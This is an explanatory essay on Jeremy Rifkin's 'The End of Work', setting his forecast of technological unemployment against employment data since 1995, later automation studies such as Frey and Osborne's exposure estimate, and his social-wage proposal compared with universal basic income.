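# Jeremy Rifkin's "The End of Work" in later debates about automation, AI and jobs

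## What Rifkin predicted in 1995, and what happened to employment

In *The End of Work* (1995), the American writer Jeremy Rifkin argued that computers were destroying jobs faster than new ones appeared, and that mass employment would therefore end. Economists call the resulting joblessness technological unemployment. Writers on robots, basic income and, more recently, generative AI (systems that produce text, code and images) have returned to the book, some treating it as an early warning and others as a false alarm. Many people make similar arguments without having got them from Rifkin, so only those who name him give direct evidence of his influence. The critics of the 1990s discussed below all name him.

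Rifkin founded and ran the Foundation on Economic Trends in Washington, and by late 1996 he had written 13 books on how technology affects the economy, society and the environment. He wrote more for voters, politicians and executives than for economists.

### The argument

Rifkin summarized the book's case the same year in a *Mother Jones* article, *Will there be a job for me in the new Information Age?* He gave Harris a longer version in *Jeremy Rifkin*, an interview for *Government Technology* just after the 1996 election.

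Rifkin argued that in earlier waves of automation, a new sector had opened in time to employ displaced workers. When machines emptied the farms, farmers found work in Henry Ford's car plants. When factories began to automate in the 1950s and 1960s, many of their workers could retrain for office jobs. He thought computers were different because they were replacing labour in farming, industry and services all at once, leaving no new sector to absorb the people who lost their jobs. U.S. Steel's workforce fell from 120,000 in 1980 to 20,000 in 1996, yet the company made more steel. Banks, insurers and retailers were meanwhile cutting layers of management.

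Rifkin granted that one new sector was emerging, the "knowledge sector" of engineers, scientists, technicians, educators and consultants. But he argued that it could never absorb the millions of workers who lost their jobs in the other three sectors, because it needed small, highly skilled teams rather than the masses of people industrial production had needed. Robert Reich, then Secretary of Labor, was urging workers to learn new skills. Rifkin replied that even if the whole workforce could do so, which he thought impossible, there would not be enough skilled jobs.

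Laura D'Andrea Tyson, who headed President Clinton's National Economic Council, raised the obvious objection after debating Rifkin on CNN. She pointed out that the car had ruined the buggy trade but created far more work on the assembly line, and she expected unforeseen products to do the same again. Rifkin called this compelling, but answered that near-workerless factories would make the new products and "near-virtual companies" would sell them. His whole forecast depends on that answer, which he presented as likely without estimating how much labour the new products would need.

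Finally, Rifkin argued that firms that cut jobs lose customers and reduce the money going into the pension funds that finance much of their investment. He also argued that people with no place in the economy turn to crime or extremism. As a precedent he cited the loss of 1.6 million blue-collar factory jobs between 1953 and 1962, which hit black workers hardest. He connected these losses with the riots that began in Watts in 1965. To avoid a repetition, he wanted a shorter working week and public pay for work in the third sector, meaning voluntary, non-profit and community organisations.

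### Ninety million "potentially vulnerable" jobs

In the Mother Jones article, Rifkin wrote that as many as 90 million jobs in a US labour force of 124 million, or 73 percent, were "potentially vulnerable to displacement by automation". His 124 million is roughly the number of people with jobs, not the whole labour force. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1996) put employment at 124.9 million and the labour force at 132.3 million in December 1995. The error matters little, because employment is the better base for calculating the share of jobs at risk.

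The figure of 90 million is less reliable. In the book, as quoted by the study-notes site SchoolWorkHelper, Rifkin says that more than 75 percent of workers in most industrial nations do simple repetitive tasks and that machines can do "many if not most" of these jobs, then gives a figure of more than 90 million. Three quarters of 124 million is 93 million, so he seems to have counted nearly every repetitive job as replaceable, although he had claimed only "many if not most" of them were.

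Even if taken at face value, the 73 percent figure measures exposure, the share of jobs that a technology could technically take over. Displacement, the actual loss of jobs to machines, happens only if an employer finds the machine cheaper than the worker and the machine can do the whole job, not just some of its tasks. Technological unemployment also requires that the displaced worker find no other work. Read as a forecast of joblessness, the figure would mean an unemployment rate above 70 percent, which Rifkin did not claim. He did predict displacement, listing secretaries, bank tellers, salesclerks, librarians and factory workers among the occupations "destined for virtual extinction". He also predicted unemployment, expecting that society would have to provide for millions whom the market no longer needed. The 73 percent figure does not support either prediction. The same gap between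 exposure and actual job loss reappeared in the 2010s with an estimate that 47 percent of US jobs were at risk.

### The record since 1995

Rifkin's forecasts have fared differently, and it is worth taking them one at a time.

Rifkin was soon proved wrong about unemployment. In 1995 he expected the economy to fall into a deep recession by the 1996 election. The annual unemployment rate was 5.6 percent in 1995, 4.9 percent in 1997 and 4.2 percent in 1999, according to the federal table *U.S. Labor Force Statistics, civilian noninstitutional population, not seasonally adjusted*. In November 2026 it was 4.0 percent. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, adds that the rate fell that month because people left the labour force, which had shrunk by a million over the year, and that payrolls fell by 6,000. The report was weak, but Carl Weinberg, an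 economist at High Frequency Economics whom Rainey quotes, read it as a sign of full employment. He saw employers as limited by a shrinking supply of workers, whereas Rifkin had forecast a surplus.

When Harris told Rifkin that American unemployment was falling, Rifkin said that the official rate of 5.4 percent left out six million men who had given up looking for work and did not account for the millions in temporary, leased or contract work. He put the real rate at 13.5 percent. His complaint about people who stop looking is reasonable, and official statisticians publish a broader rate that partly addresses it by adding people who want a job and have looked within the past year, and part-timers who want full-time work. That rate was 7.9 percent in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Rifkin's figure also included temporary and freelance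 workers, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. But temporary workers have jobs, even if bad ones, so counting them as jobless assumes part of what he had to prove.

Total employment rose 31 percent, from 124.9 million people in December 1995 to 163.6 million in October 2026. The adult population grew faster, by 38 percent, so the share of people aged 16 and over who had a job fell from 62.6 to 59.3 percent. Of all the official figures, this one best supports Rifkin's prediction, but it includes retired people, so an ageing population lowers it even without automation. The employment rate at ages 25 to 54 is a cleaner test. It was 80.5 percent in February 2025, according to FRED's *Employment-Population Ratio* (2025), from the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. In August 2026, 83.4 percent of that age group were working or looking for work, according to FRED's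 *Labor Force Participation Rate* (2026). Unemployment among people aged 25 and over was 3.4 percent, so the employment rate at ages 25 to 54 was probably still about 80 percent. That rate is hard to reconcile with the end of mass employment, whatever the exact rate was in 1995.

Rifkin was right that factory work would decline, but he overestimated how far. He told Harris that 17 percent of American workers were then on the factory floor, and that the world would see "the virtual elimination of the blue-collar factory worker" by 2020. The decline has been steep, but in October 2026 US manufacturers still employed 12.7 million people, or 8.0 percent of payroll jobs. Green Left's review of the book, *Capitalism without work?*, reports a bolder forecast that Rifkin borrowed from the International Metalworkers Federation, that within 30 years 2 percent of the world's labour force might be enough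 to make all the goods the world needed. That period has now passed, and American factories have recently been adding jobs, with a gain of 101,000 between December 2025 and October 2026.

Rifkin was most accurate about the middle of the labour market. In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015), an essay on automation in general, the MIT economist David Autor describes how clerical, sales and skilled blue-collar occupations shrank as a share of US employment between 1980 and 2010, while professional and managerial work grew at the top and low-paid personal services grew at the bottom. Rifkin expected roughly this split. Autor warns against attributing it to computers alone, since trade, offshoring and weaker unions also contributed. Rifkin also underestimated how many jobs there would be at the top. Managers and professionals made up 45 percent of employed Americans in October 2026. That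 official category is wider than Rifkin's knowledge sector, but his sector already included educators and consultants, and his prediction of "never enough jobs" now looks poor. The occupations he expected to disappear also survived, with 16.2 million people still working in office and administrative support and 13.9 million in sales.

Non-profit employment grew as Rifkin had hoped. According to his own figures in *The End of Work, Revisited* (strategy+business, 2014), non-profits employed more than 10 percent of the US workforce, and during the 2007–09 recession they gained jobs at 1.9 percent a year while the private sector lost them at 3.7 percent. But the sector grew beside a large market economy, whereas in 1995 he had wanted it as a refuge from a collapsing one.

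### Why most economists rejected the forecast

The Foundation on Economic Trends' page for *The End of Work* carries praise from Robert Heilbroner and from the Nobel laureate Wassily Leontief, who wrote that most economists were reluctant to discuss the problem. Most economists thought the problem was smaller than Rifkin did. Their standard objection is that arguments like his rest on the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken assumption that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so that people permanently lose whatever work a machine does.

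The charge fits Rifkin only loosely. He acknowledged that earlier machines had created more work than they destroyed, but denied that this would happen again. The better objection is that he underrated the compensation mechanisms through which automation can raise demand for labour elsewhere: lower prices, higher incomes, new tasks and new industries.

The first effect is on prices. Suppose 100 workers make 1,000 chairs a week, which sell at $100 each. A machine doubles output per worker from 10 chairs to 20, and competition halves the price to $50 (ignoring the cost of wood and of the machine). If demand is elastic, buyers respond strongly and might want 3,000 chairs a week, which takes 150 workers, 50 more than before. If demand is inelastic, they might want only 1,200, which takes 60 workers, so 40 lose their jobs. Employment stays the same if they want 2,000. In general, if output per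 worker rises by a factor *a*, the price falls in proportion, and the price elasticity of demand is a constant ε, then employment in the trade changes by a factor of *a*^(ε−1). It rises when ε is above one and falls when ε is below one.

In the inelastic case, 40 jobs are lost, but buyers who used to spend $100,000 a week on chairs now spend $60,000 and have $40,000 left over. If they spend it on things that take as much labour per dollar as chairs once did, one worker for every $1,000, the money supports 40 new jobs and total employment returns to 100. Rifkin disagrees with the economists about this income mechanism. His reply to Tyson amounts to saying that the $40,000 will go to near-workerless factories. At one worker for every $4,000, it would support only 10 jobs, and 30 people would stay unemployed.

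The dispute is therefore over how much labour goes into whatever people buy next. The evidence so far supports the economists. Autor notes that farming employed 41 percent of the US workforce in 1900 and 2 percent in 2000, while food took a falling share of household budgets, an example of inelastic demand on a national scale. Households spent the money on other things. Cars put blacksmiths and stable hands out of work, but motels and fast-food restaurants grew up to serve motorists. Richer households also buy more restaurant meals, haircuts, cleaning and fitness classes, where little of the work has been automated. Autor calculates that an average US worker in 2015 could have matched the income of 1915 by working about 17 weeks a year, but few choose to work so little.

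The remaining mechanism is new tasks. Most jobs are bundles of tasks, and when a machine does some of them cheaply and reliably, the rest usually become more valuable. Autor's example, taken from the economist James Bessen, is bank tellers, whose job Rifkin listed among those that would disappear. The number of cash machines in the United States rose from about 100,000 to 400,000 between 1995 and 2010, but the number of tellers also rose, from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks, freed by deregulation, opened more of them. Between 1988 and 2004, tellers per branch fell by more than a third, while the number of urban branches rose by more than 40 percent. Tellers moved from counting cash to selling loans and credit cards. The example is weaker than it looks, because tellers shrank as a share of all workers and the figures end before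 most people banked by phone.

Autor does not treat these mechanisms as laws. A labourer who is good with a shovel but cannot drive an excavator will probably see his wages fall. New workers can enter the jobs that machines make more valuable and hold down pay there. The gains may go mostly to the owners of the machines. He writes that no economic law guarantees every adult a living from "sound mind and good character". The mechanisms explain why Rifkin's conclusion did not follow from his premises, but they do not rule out that it could come true under other conditions.

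### Early critics

Rifkin also had critics who were not economists. Jonas, a fellow of the Hudson Institute, disputed his claims one by one in *Technology and the Work Force* (1997), published by the free-market Foundation for Economic Education. Rifkin had claimed that the ranks of the unemployed were growing daily; Jonas replied that 14 million jobs had been lost since 1991 but 15.5 million had been created. Rifkin had also claimed that new jobs were mostly badly paid. Jonas cited official figures showing that 68 percent of the net growth in full-time jobs between February 1994 and February 1996 was in categories that paid above the median, though he conceded that earnings had fallen for people with no more than a high-school diploma. Jonas had the stronger case on the evidence of the time. But he also argued that an economy may need 50 years to absorb a technology as large as the computer.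 If so, low unemployment in 1997 was no more conclusive than the layoffs Rifkin cited.

The Marxist philosopher George Caffentzis argued in 1998 that Rifkin had misunderstood both services and capitalism. "Services" is a leftover category that covers almost anything one person does for another, he argued, so nobody can show in advance that machines will exhaust it. Caffentzis said that neither he nor Rifkin knew whether new services would employ everyone. His deeper objection was that profit comes from labour, so capitalism would lose its source of profit if most people did non-profit work. He argued that employers would sooner find new people to exploit, in prisons, sweatshops and unpaid housework. Readers who reject the labour theory of value can dismiss his objection about profit but still accept his point about services, which employment since then has supported.

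The labour scholar Lance Compa was the friendliest of the three. His review, *A World Without Work?* (Compa, 1995), appeared in an environmental magazine. He praised Rifkin as a pamphleteer "in the best sense" and urged trade unionists to buy the book and pass it around, but he did not believe its premise. He wrote that there was plenty of work to be done and plenty of people who wanted to do it, and that the questions that mattered were the old ones of wages, hours and security. Rifkin proposed funding third-sector work with a value added tax, which Compa disliked because it falls hardest on the poor. Compa also suspected that the whole scheme would leave people in "shared genteel poverty".

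### Rifkin's revisions

Rifkin initially stood by his prediction. According to the publisher's summary of the 2004 paperback, *The end of work* (2004), jobs were still disappearing "at an alarming rate" in the middle of an economic recovery. In 2014 he told strategy+business that he was more optimistic than in 1995, chiefly because non-profits had grown faster than he had envisioned. He said US non-profit revenues had risen by 41 percent after inflation between 2000 and 2010, against 16.4 percent for the economy as a whole. His optimism was about where people would go when market jobs disappeared, and he still maintained in his new book of that year, *The Zero Marginal Cost Society*, that digital technology was replacing workers.

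He made a larger change to his prediction in *Interview with Jeremy Rifkin*, an undated interview by the German telephone company Deutsche Telekom. Asked why digitisation kills jobs, he replied that two generations of "massive employment" would come first, because people would have to build the new networks for energy, communication and transport. He expected work for both semi-skilled workers and professionals in nearly every industry. Small supervisory workforces would be enough to run the economy only once this infrastructure was in place, by 2040 to 2050.

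Rifkin's new forecast substantially corrects the old one for the years up to 2040. In 1996 he had told secretaries, bank tellers and middle managers that their jobs would probably be gone in five years, and had denied that any new source of mass market employment was coming. He now identified such a source, but only until 2040. After that he still predicted the same outcome as before, and he does not explain why a later critic who, like Tyson, expected new products and new work would be wrong once the building is finished. Because he chose a date so far off, the monthly employment figures, which had counted heavily against his first forecast, could not be used to test the new one.

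## How the automation debate of the 2010s used the book

After the recession of 2007–09, American companies resumed buying machines well before they resumed hiring. Unemployment had risen by 5.7 percentage points in under two and a half years, the largest increase of the postwar period, yet by 2010 investment in equipment and software had recovered to 95 percent of its peak. Rifkin's argument attracted interest again. *The Economist* called it prophetic in 2011, and in 2014 *strategy+business* wrote that his view now sounded "far more likely, and far less ominous".

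Some books and papers of the 2010s estimate how exposed jobs are to automation, and others describe the displacement of workers. Few go as far as Rifkin, who predicted lasting technological unemployment.

### Displacement without the end of work

The figures on hiring and investment come from *Race Against The Machine* (Brynjolfsson and McAfee, 2012), the two MIT researchers' summary of their ebook from the year before. They weighed three explanations for the missing jobs: slow growth (the cyclical explanation), too little innovation (the stagnation explanation) and too much innovation. They called the third the "end of work" argument, after Rifkin's book, and quoted his claim that displacement was "forcing millions onto the unemployment rolls". They thought that low unemployment before the recession had done much to discredit this fear and that most economists still ignored it, but they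 wanted to bring the argument into the mainstream.

They shared one of Rifkin's main premises. They argued that computers improve much faster than steam engines or electric motors ever did and have uses in almost every industry. In their account, computers already mattered to the 60 percent of workers who process information, and increasingly to the other 40 percent. Rifkin had likewise argued that computers would affect every sector at once.

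Brynjolfsson and McAfee disagreed with Rifkin about what would happen to the workers. Rifkin thought that even a fully retrained workforce would find too few skilled jobs. Brynjolfsson and McAfee thought that computers "lack intuition and creativity", so people who learned to work with them would become more valuable. They also expected entrepreneurs to invent businesses that combined idle mid-skilled workers with cheap technology. They expected some people with the wrong skills to lose jobs or pay, and warned that technological unemployment would spread if education and institutions failed to keep up, but they thought the right policies could prevent mass joblessness.

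The slow recovery was poor evidence for any of this, because firms hire less when demand is weak, whether or not machines are improving. The jobs did come back, as the cyclical explanation predicted. Brynjolfsson and McAfee had thought that explanation incomplete, and the return of jobs does not refute their separate point that typical incomes had stopped growing strongly long before the recession.

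Rifkin seems to have dropped out of Brynjolfsson and McAfee's next book, *The Second Machine Age* (2014). They wrote about "bounty", the growing volume and variety of goods, and "spread", the widening gap between economic winners and losers. They warned that companies would need fewer of some kinds of workers and that there had never been a worse time to have only ordinary skills. The index lists Keynes, Ned Ludd and Wassily Leontief, who had praised *The End of Work*, but not Rifkin. An index can miss a passing mention, but he evidently no longer represented one of the main positions in the debate.

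### Exposure: 47 percent, 73 percent and 9 percent

In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) of Oxford made the decade's most famous estimate of how many American jobs computers could take over. Economists had usually assumed that computers could do only routine tasks, for which a programmer can write down the rules. In 2004 Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had cited driving in traffic as a task computers could not do, but in 2010 Google announced that it had self-driving cars. Frey and Osborne therefore asked what would still limit machines that could learn from large amounts of data.

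Frey and Osborne began with a US government database of what each occupation involves. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations, giving each a 1 if computers could do all its tasks and a 0 if not. They chose only occupations they felt confident about. Then they picked nine variables from the database to represent three things they thought machines still did badly. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces represented perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts represented creativity. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others represented social intelligence.

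Next, Frey and Osborne trained a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical model that predicts a case's label from the labels of similar cases. Each occupation is a point with nine coordinates, and the model gives it a score *f* based largely on the labels of nearby occupations. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−*f*)) converts the score into a probability, so a score of 0 becomes 50 percent and 2 becomes 88 percent. They applied the model to 702 occupations, which covered 97 percent of US employment, and called an occupation high-risk if its probability was above 70 percent. High-risk occupations employed 47 percent of workers.

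That figure is the share of workers in occupations whose probability of automation is above a cut-off, though it is easy to misread as the share of jobs that will probably disappear. Suppose three occupations employ 100 people each and have probabilities of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.6. The method counts everyone in the first two and nobody in the third, so 67 percent of the workers are at high risk, although the average probability is 75 percent. With a cut-off of 0.8, the share at high risk would fall to 33 percent without any change in the technology.

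Frey and Osborne tested the model by training it on half of the labelled occupations and predicting the labels of the rest, repeating this with 100 random splits. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled safe, the model ranked them correctly about 89 percent of the time. This shows that the researchers labelled consistently, but the test could not detect a mistake they made consistently. The model gave writers, application developers and mathematicians a less than 5 percent probability of automation, which looks too low now that generative AI produces prose, code and proofs.

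Frey and Osborne said explicitly that they had measured exposure. They made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", because that would also depend on wages, the price of machines, regulation and public acceptance. Elsewhere they were less careful. They wrote that computers were likely to replace most workers in transport and logistics and the bulk of office staff, and suggested a period of "perhaps a decade or two". Millions of Americans still do office work thirteen years later, but such passages gave readers some reason to take the 47 percent as a forecast of displacement.

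They did not predict technological unemployment. Their economic model divides labour into work that computers can do, *L*_S, and work that they cannot, *L*_NS. With computer capital *C*, output is

*Q* = (*L*_S + *C*)^(1−β) × *L*_NS^β,

where β lies between 0 and 1. Computers substitute perfectly for the first kind of labour, so its wage falls with the price of computing. But more computing makes the second kind more productive. If β is one half, quadrupling *L*_S + *C* doubles what an extra hour of *L*_NS adds to output. Workers respond by moving into the safer tasks, and nobody in the model ends up permanently jobless. In their conclusion, Frey and Osborne expected low-skilled workers to move into work that needs creative and social skills, provided they could acquire them. Rifkin had denied that there would be enough such jobs.

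There is also no direct evidence that Rifkin influenced them. Their reference list does not include him. They open with Keynes's prediction of technological unemployment and cite *Race Against the Machine* repeatedly, mostly for what computers had recently become able to do.

Frey and Osborne's 47 percent is still a useful comparison for Rifkin's 73 percent, since both estimate the share of jobs exposed to automation. Computers could do far more in 2013 than in 1995, yet the later figure is much lower, so the gap must come largely from different ways of counting. Rifkin seems to have included nearly every repetitive job. Frey and Osborne labelled an occupation automatable only if a machine could do all of it, and they published a procedure that others could repeat and criticise.

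Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn criticised Frey and Osborne for treating everyone in an occupation alike. Counting by task, they estimated that 9 percent of jobs in 21 OECD countries were at high risk, as Aliende and Franco (2025) report in *Labor in the Age of Automation*, a review of research on the "end of work". In a group of 100 bookkeepers, for example, 20 might only enter data while 80 also advise clients. If the occupation scores above the cut-off, Frey and Osborne count all 100, while a count based on what each person does might include only the 20. Counting by task is the better way to estimate how many whole jobs a machine could take over, but it still measures exposure to automation, not job losses. An employer may keep the 20 because the software costs too much, or may buy it, give the advisory work to 50 of the other 80 and dismiss the rest.

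### Ford's case that no sector will absorb the displaced

Martin Ford, a software developer who also ran a small business, came much closer to Rifkin's prediction. He began to think seriously about automation during the 2008 financial crisis and published *The Lights in the Tunnel* the following year. In it he suggested that collision-avoidance systems might "over time" lead to self-driving cars. Google introduced one within a year, and Ford later admitted that he had underestimated the speed of change.

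Ford (2015), in *Rise of the Robots*, conceded that economists had been right to dismiss fears about automation in the past. Like Rifkin, he accepted that displaced workers had always found work in a new sector. He thought this was because each technology was fairly specialised and disrupted one sector at a time. But he expected information technology to make virtually every industry less labour-intensive, possibly quite fast, so displaced workers would find the other sectors shedding labour too. New industries would not absorb them either, because those industries would use labour-saving technology from the start. His examples were Google and Facebook, which had become enormously valuable while employing very few people for their size.

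Ford also rejected retraining as a general answer. He argued that the jobs in danger were the "predictable" ones, those that a person or a learning algorithm could learn from a detailed record of past work. Long training gives such jobs little protection. A radiologist needs at least 13 years of training after high school, but much of the job is interpreting images, and computers were rapidly improving at that. Like Rifkin, Ford expected that an economy that sheds workers would run short of customers.

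Much of Ford's argument is Rifkin's case with newer examples. His point about Google and Facebook, for example, matches Rifkin's answer to Laura Tyson that firms with almost no workers would make the new products. But this similarity does not show that Ford borrowed from Rifkin. Ford traced his interest in the subject to his work in software and to watching technology reduce his need for employees.

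Ford's argument has the same gap as Rifkin's. Google's small payroll shows that one kind of new company needs few workers, but it doesn't show how much labour goes into the other things people buy. Ford wrote that health care and higher education had so far been "highly resistant" to disruption, and he worried that this would make them ever more expensive. But displaced workers might find jobs in large sectors like these, where people want more of the service and machines have trouble doing the work.

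He also relied on a report that the US economy had created no net new jobs between 2000 and 2010. The economy needed about a million new jobs a year to keep up with the growing workforce, so he counted ten million as missing. The decade ended just after the worst rise in unemployment since the war, so this total includes the effect of the recession as well as any effect of technology. His figures on pay are better evidence that workers were becoming worse off. Between 1973 and 2013, productivity rose by 107 percent, while the pay of a typical production or nonsupervisory worker fell by 13 percent after inflation. Falling pay is a serious problem, but it does not show that the economy is running out of work.

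### Historians and economists who cited Rifkin

Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, looked for earlier cases of what Rifkin and Ford feared. In Britain they found severe displacement but little sign of large-scale technological unemployment. After 1815 factories quickly wiped out the handloom weavers and frame knitters who worked at home, and the incomes of most such workers fell while factory wages rose. By many estimates, wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity. But the machines could replace only a limited range of human activities, and they created work for mechanics, supervisors and accountants. New products also opened industries that economists had failed to foresee, and a weaver's child might become a telegraph operator.

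One paper cites Rifkin twice. It first places his book beside Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano* as an example of the fear that people without work lose part of their humanity. That is only part of Rifkin's view, since he also wanted a shorter working week and hoped that people would find a purpose in the third sector. The paper later uses him as a warning to forecasters. It calls it "frighteningly plausible" that this time will be different, because future machines may reason, see and make quick decisions, but notes that others have made such predictions before. As an example, it quotes Rifkin's comparison of the spread of technology to a "deadly epidemic" and the 2 percent forecast he had borrowed from a union leader.

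Mokyr and colleagues worried less about shorter hours than about who gets the free time. Annual hours per worker in the rich Western economies fell from about 2,950 in 1870 to 1,500 in 1998, and few people would call that a disaster. But between 1965 and 2003, Americans who had not finished high school gained almost ten hours of leisure a week, while college graduates gained less than one. Outright declines in work among the less skilled accounted for part of the gap. Work could therefore become scarcer for some people while the best educated work longer than before, a possibility that Rifkin's picture of a general collapse tends to hide.

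The labour economist Richard Freeman also included *The End of Work* among ten key references for his article, together with *Race Against the Machine* and Frey and Osborne's paper, according to IZA World of Labor's *References for Who owns the robots rules the world*. This suggests that he thought the book relevant, but doesn't show that he accepted its forecast.

### Counting the votes for and against Rifkin

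Thirty years after the book appeared, Aliende and Franco tried to find out how economists had judged it. They searched academic databases for the phrase "end of work", excluded unrelated results such as medical studies of tiredness at the end of the workday, and used mapping software to find other much-cited articles connected to the first set. This gave them 31 works with 22,782 citations in total. They read the 11 most cited closely and classed three as mainly in favour of Rifkin's thesis and eight as against it. The three in favour were Frey and Osborne's paper, a 2017 article on AI by Makridakis, and Acemoglu and Restrepo's study of robots in the United States.

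The method cannot show how much influence Rifkin had, because a work could enter the sample without citing him. The obvious example is Frey and Osborne's paper, which accounts for more than half of all the citations. Aliende and Franco also wrongly treat its 47 percent figure as support for Rifkin, although Frey and Osborne declined to predict how many jobs would be lost and expected workers to move into other tasks.

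Counting Frey and Osborne on Rifkin's side changes the apparent balance of opinion. The three works in favour have 14,088 citations and the eight against have 8,048, which gives Rifkin's side 64 percent of the total. Without Frey and Osborne, its share drops to 18 percent. Citations are a poor measure of agreement in any case, since people often cite a famous estimate to dispute it.

Aliende and Franco are inconsistent in other classifications. Their table lists an article by Mokyr and his co-authors as against Rifkin, but their text includes it among those that mostly support him. The table lists Makridakis as in favour, but one passage of the text groups him with writers who doubt that automation will soon cause mass job losses.

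The table also attributes proposals to authors who were only quoting them. Under Autor it lists a guaranteed minimum income, government jobs for the long-term unemployed, two years of free college and a federal employment service. A US government commission made these recommendations in 1966, and Autor's essay quotes them from a newspaper of the time. The commission concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work", which is close to the opposite of Rifkin's forecast. Aliende and Franco make a similar mistake with Mokyr and his co-authors, listing a remark by Lawrence Summers about the satisfactions of work as the three historians' policy. The historians quote Summers but then suggest that attitudes to work may be cultural and could change.

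The studies of actual employment collected in the review bear on Rifkin's forecast more directly than any exposure figure. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that employment and wages fell in the parts of the United States where industrial robots spread. Klenert and colleagues found that European industries with more robots tended to have more jobs, and Borland and Coelli found that total hours worked per person in Australia had held steady. Autor and Salomons found that productivity growth had not reduced employment overall, but had shifted it from middle-skilled to highly skilled workers. The results differ on how much displacement robots cause, and the American study supports Rifkin on local job losses, but none of the studies found the general collapse in employment that he predicted.

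## Rifkin's social wage and the case for universal basic income

*The End of Work* is mostly a forecast, but Rifkin also proposed a social wage for people no longer needed in the market economy, who would have to work to receive it. Some later writers wrongly describe this as universal basic income (UBI), which is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no means test and no duty to work.

### A shorter week, a tax break and a social wage

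Rifkin wanted a 30-hour week for people who kept their market jobs. In *Work, Social Capital, and the Rebirth of the Civil Society*, a conference paper from the late 1990s, he set 2005 as the target date. Employers would object to the cost, so he pointed to France, where the government had agreed to give companies tax credits for shortening the work week from 39 hours to 35 without cutting pay. He expected the treasury to recover the money because more people would be paying taxes and fewer would be on welfare.

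A firm that employs 30 people for 40 hours a week uses 1,200 hours of labour. If the working week is cut to 30 hours, the same work takes 40 people, so ten unemployed people find jobs. But if weekly pay stays the same, each hour of labour costs a third more, which gives the firm a reason to buy a machine or produce less. The firm will create all ten jobs only if it still wants 1,200 hours at the higher price. Economists accused Rifkin of assuming a fixed amount of work, and that criticism applies more to the shorter working week than to his forecast.

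He also wanted to encourage people with jobs to volunteer by giving them a tax break. A 1995 *New York Times* article in Elon University's database of predictions describes it as a tax credit, but *What is Wrong with this Picture?* (Black, 1995), a hostile review, quotes the book as offering a "tax deduction for every hour given". A credit comes off the tax bill, whereas a deduction comes off taxable income, so its value depends on the taxpayer's rate. If the government valued 100 hours at $10 each, the deduction would save $280 for someone taxed at 28 percent, $150 for someone taxed at 15 percent, and nothing for someone with no taxable income.

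In *The Alternative to Welfare* (1998), adapted from *The End of Work* (1995), Rifkin proposed a social wage for people without market jobs. State and federal governments would pay it, in place of welfare, to permanently unemployed people who agreed to retrain and take community jobs in the third sector. Non-profit organisations would get grants to recruit and train them. Rifkin wanted to extend the scheme to skilled workers and managers, with job grades and a salary scale like the civil service's, so some people could receive a much larger social wage than others.

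Rifkin proposed to pay for the scheme with savings on welfare, by ending subsidies to multinational companies (he put these at $104 billion in 1993) and by cutting military spending. He also wanted a value added tax of 5 to 7 percent on non-essential goods and services, which he said would raise billions more than the scheme needed. He named neither a wage nor a number of recipients, so this claim can only be checked roughly. Americans consumed about $5 trillion of goods and services in 1995. If half of that was non-essential, the tax would have raised $125 billion to $175 billion, enough to pay 8 to 12 million people $15,000 a year. That would have covered the 7.4 million Americans then unemployed, but only a fraction of the 90 million workers whose jobs Rifkin called vulnerable.

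Black, an anarchist who wanted to abolish work altogether, thought the social wage resembled workfare. He also asked why automation would eliminate jobs in businesses but not in charities. If the third sector had work for millions, he argued, the world was not close to running out of work. Rifkin's comment to Harris that running a daycare centre for 30 children was too complicated for any twenty-first-century machine partly answers this. He may be right, but businesses run daycare centres too. They don't run more, largely because many parents cannot pay enough, and a subsidy would fix that whether the employer was a charity or a company.

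### Four schemes compared

Universal basic income (UBI), a negative income tax and a public job guarantee are the usual alternatives to Rifkin's social wage. The Belgian philosopher Van Parijs (2013), UBI's best-known academic defender, describes it as a payment to every member of society as an individual. A negative income tax, which the economist Milton Friedman proposed, tops up low incomes and shrinks as people earn more. Under a job guarantee, the government offers paid work to anyone who wants it.

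| | Who receives it | What they must do | What it replaces | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social wage | People the market no longer employs | Train for and do a third-sector job | Many welfare programmes | Consumers, through a value added tax; also the military budget and subsidised companies |
| UBI | Everyone | Nothing | Some benefits or none, depending on the version | Taxpayers; advocates differ on which tax |
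| Negative income tax | People with low incomes | Report their income | Most welfare programmes, in Friedman's version | Income-tax payers |
| Job guarantee | Anyone who wants a job | Do the public job | Some unemployment benefits, depending on the version | The government, from general funds |

Suppose Ana and Ben are jobless and have no other income. Ana does 20 hours of community work a week and Ben does none. Van Parijs and his co-author Yannick Vanderborght suggest a UBI of a quarter of GDP per head, which was $1,163 a month in the United States according to Understanding Society's *Jobs, basic income, and the future of the techno-market economy* (2017). Suppose also that the social wage and the job guarantee each pay this amount for 20 hours a week, and that the negative income tax pays it to people who earn nothing.

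Ana and Ben each get $1,163 under either UBI or the negative income tax. Under the social wage, Ana gets $1,163 if a non-profit has taken her on through the programme, while Ben gets only whatever welfare remains. Under a job guarantee, Ana gets $1,163 if the government accepts her community work as a public job or if she takes another one, and Ben gets nothing until he accepts a job. Neither gains anything from Rifkin's tax deduction.

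UBI and a negative income tax can leave people with identical incomes. If Ben finds a job at $1,000 a month, a negative income tax that withdraws 50 cents for each dollar he earns reduces his payment from $1,163 to $663, so his total income is $1,663. Under UBI he keeps the full payment and has $2,163 before tax. But if a 50 percent tax on earnings funds the UBI, he pays $500 and also ends up with $1,663. Rifkin's scheme is much closer to a job guarantee, with non-profits as the employers.

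### How Rifkin came to be credited with UBI

In their 2025 review of the "end of work" debate, Aliende and Franco list "establishing universal basic income" among Rifkin's policies. This mistake is easy to make, partly because his own organisation, the Foundation on Economic Trends, summarises the book as calling for "new approaches to providing income and purchasing power", without mentioning work. The term "basic income" is also used loosely. Social Europe's *The Alternative Facts Of The Basic Income Movement* complains that almost all the items in a basic income newsletter were about guaranteed minimum incomes for people in need.

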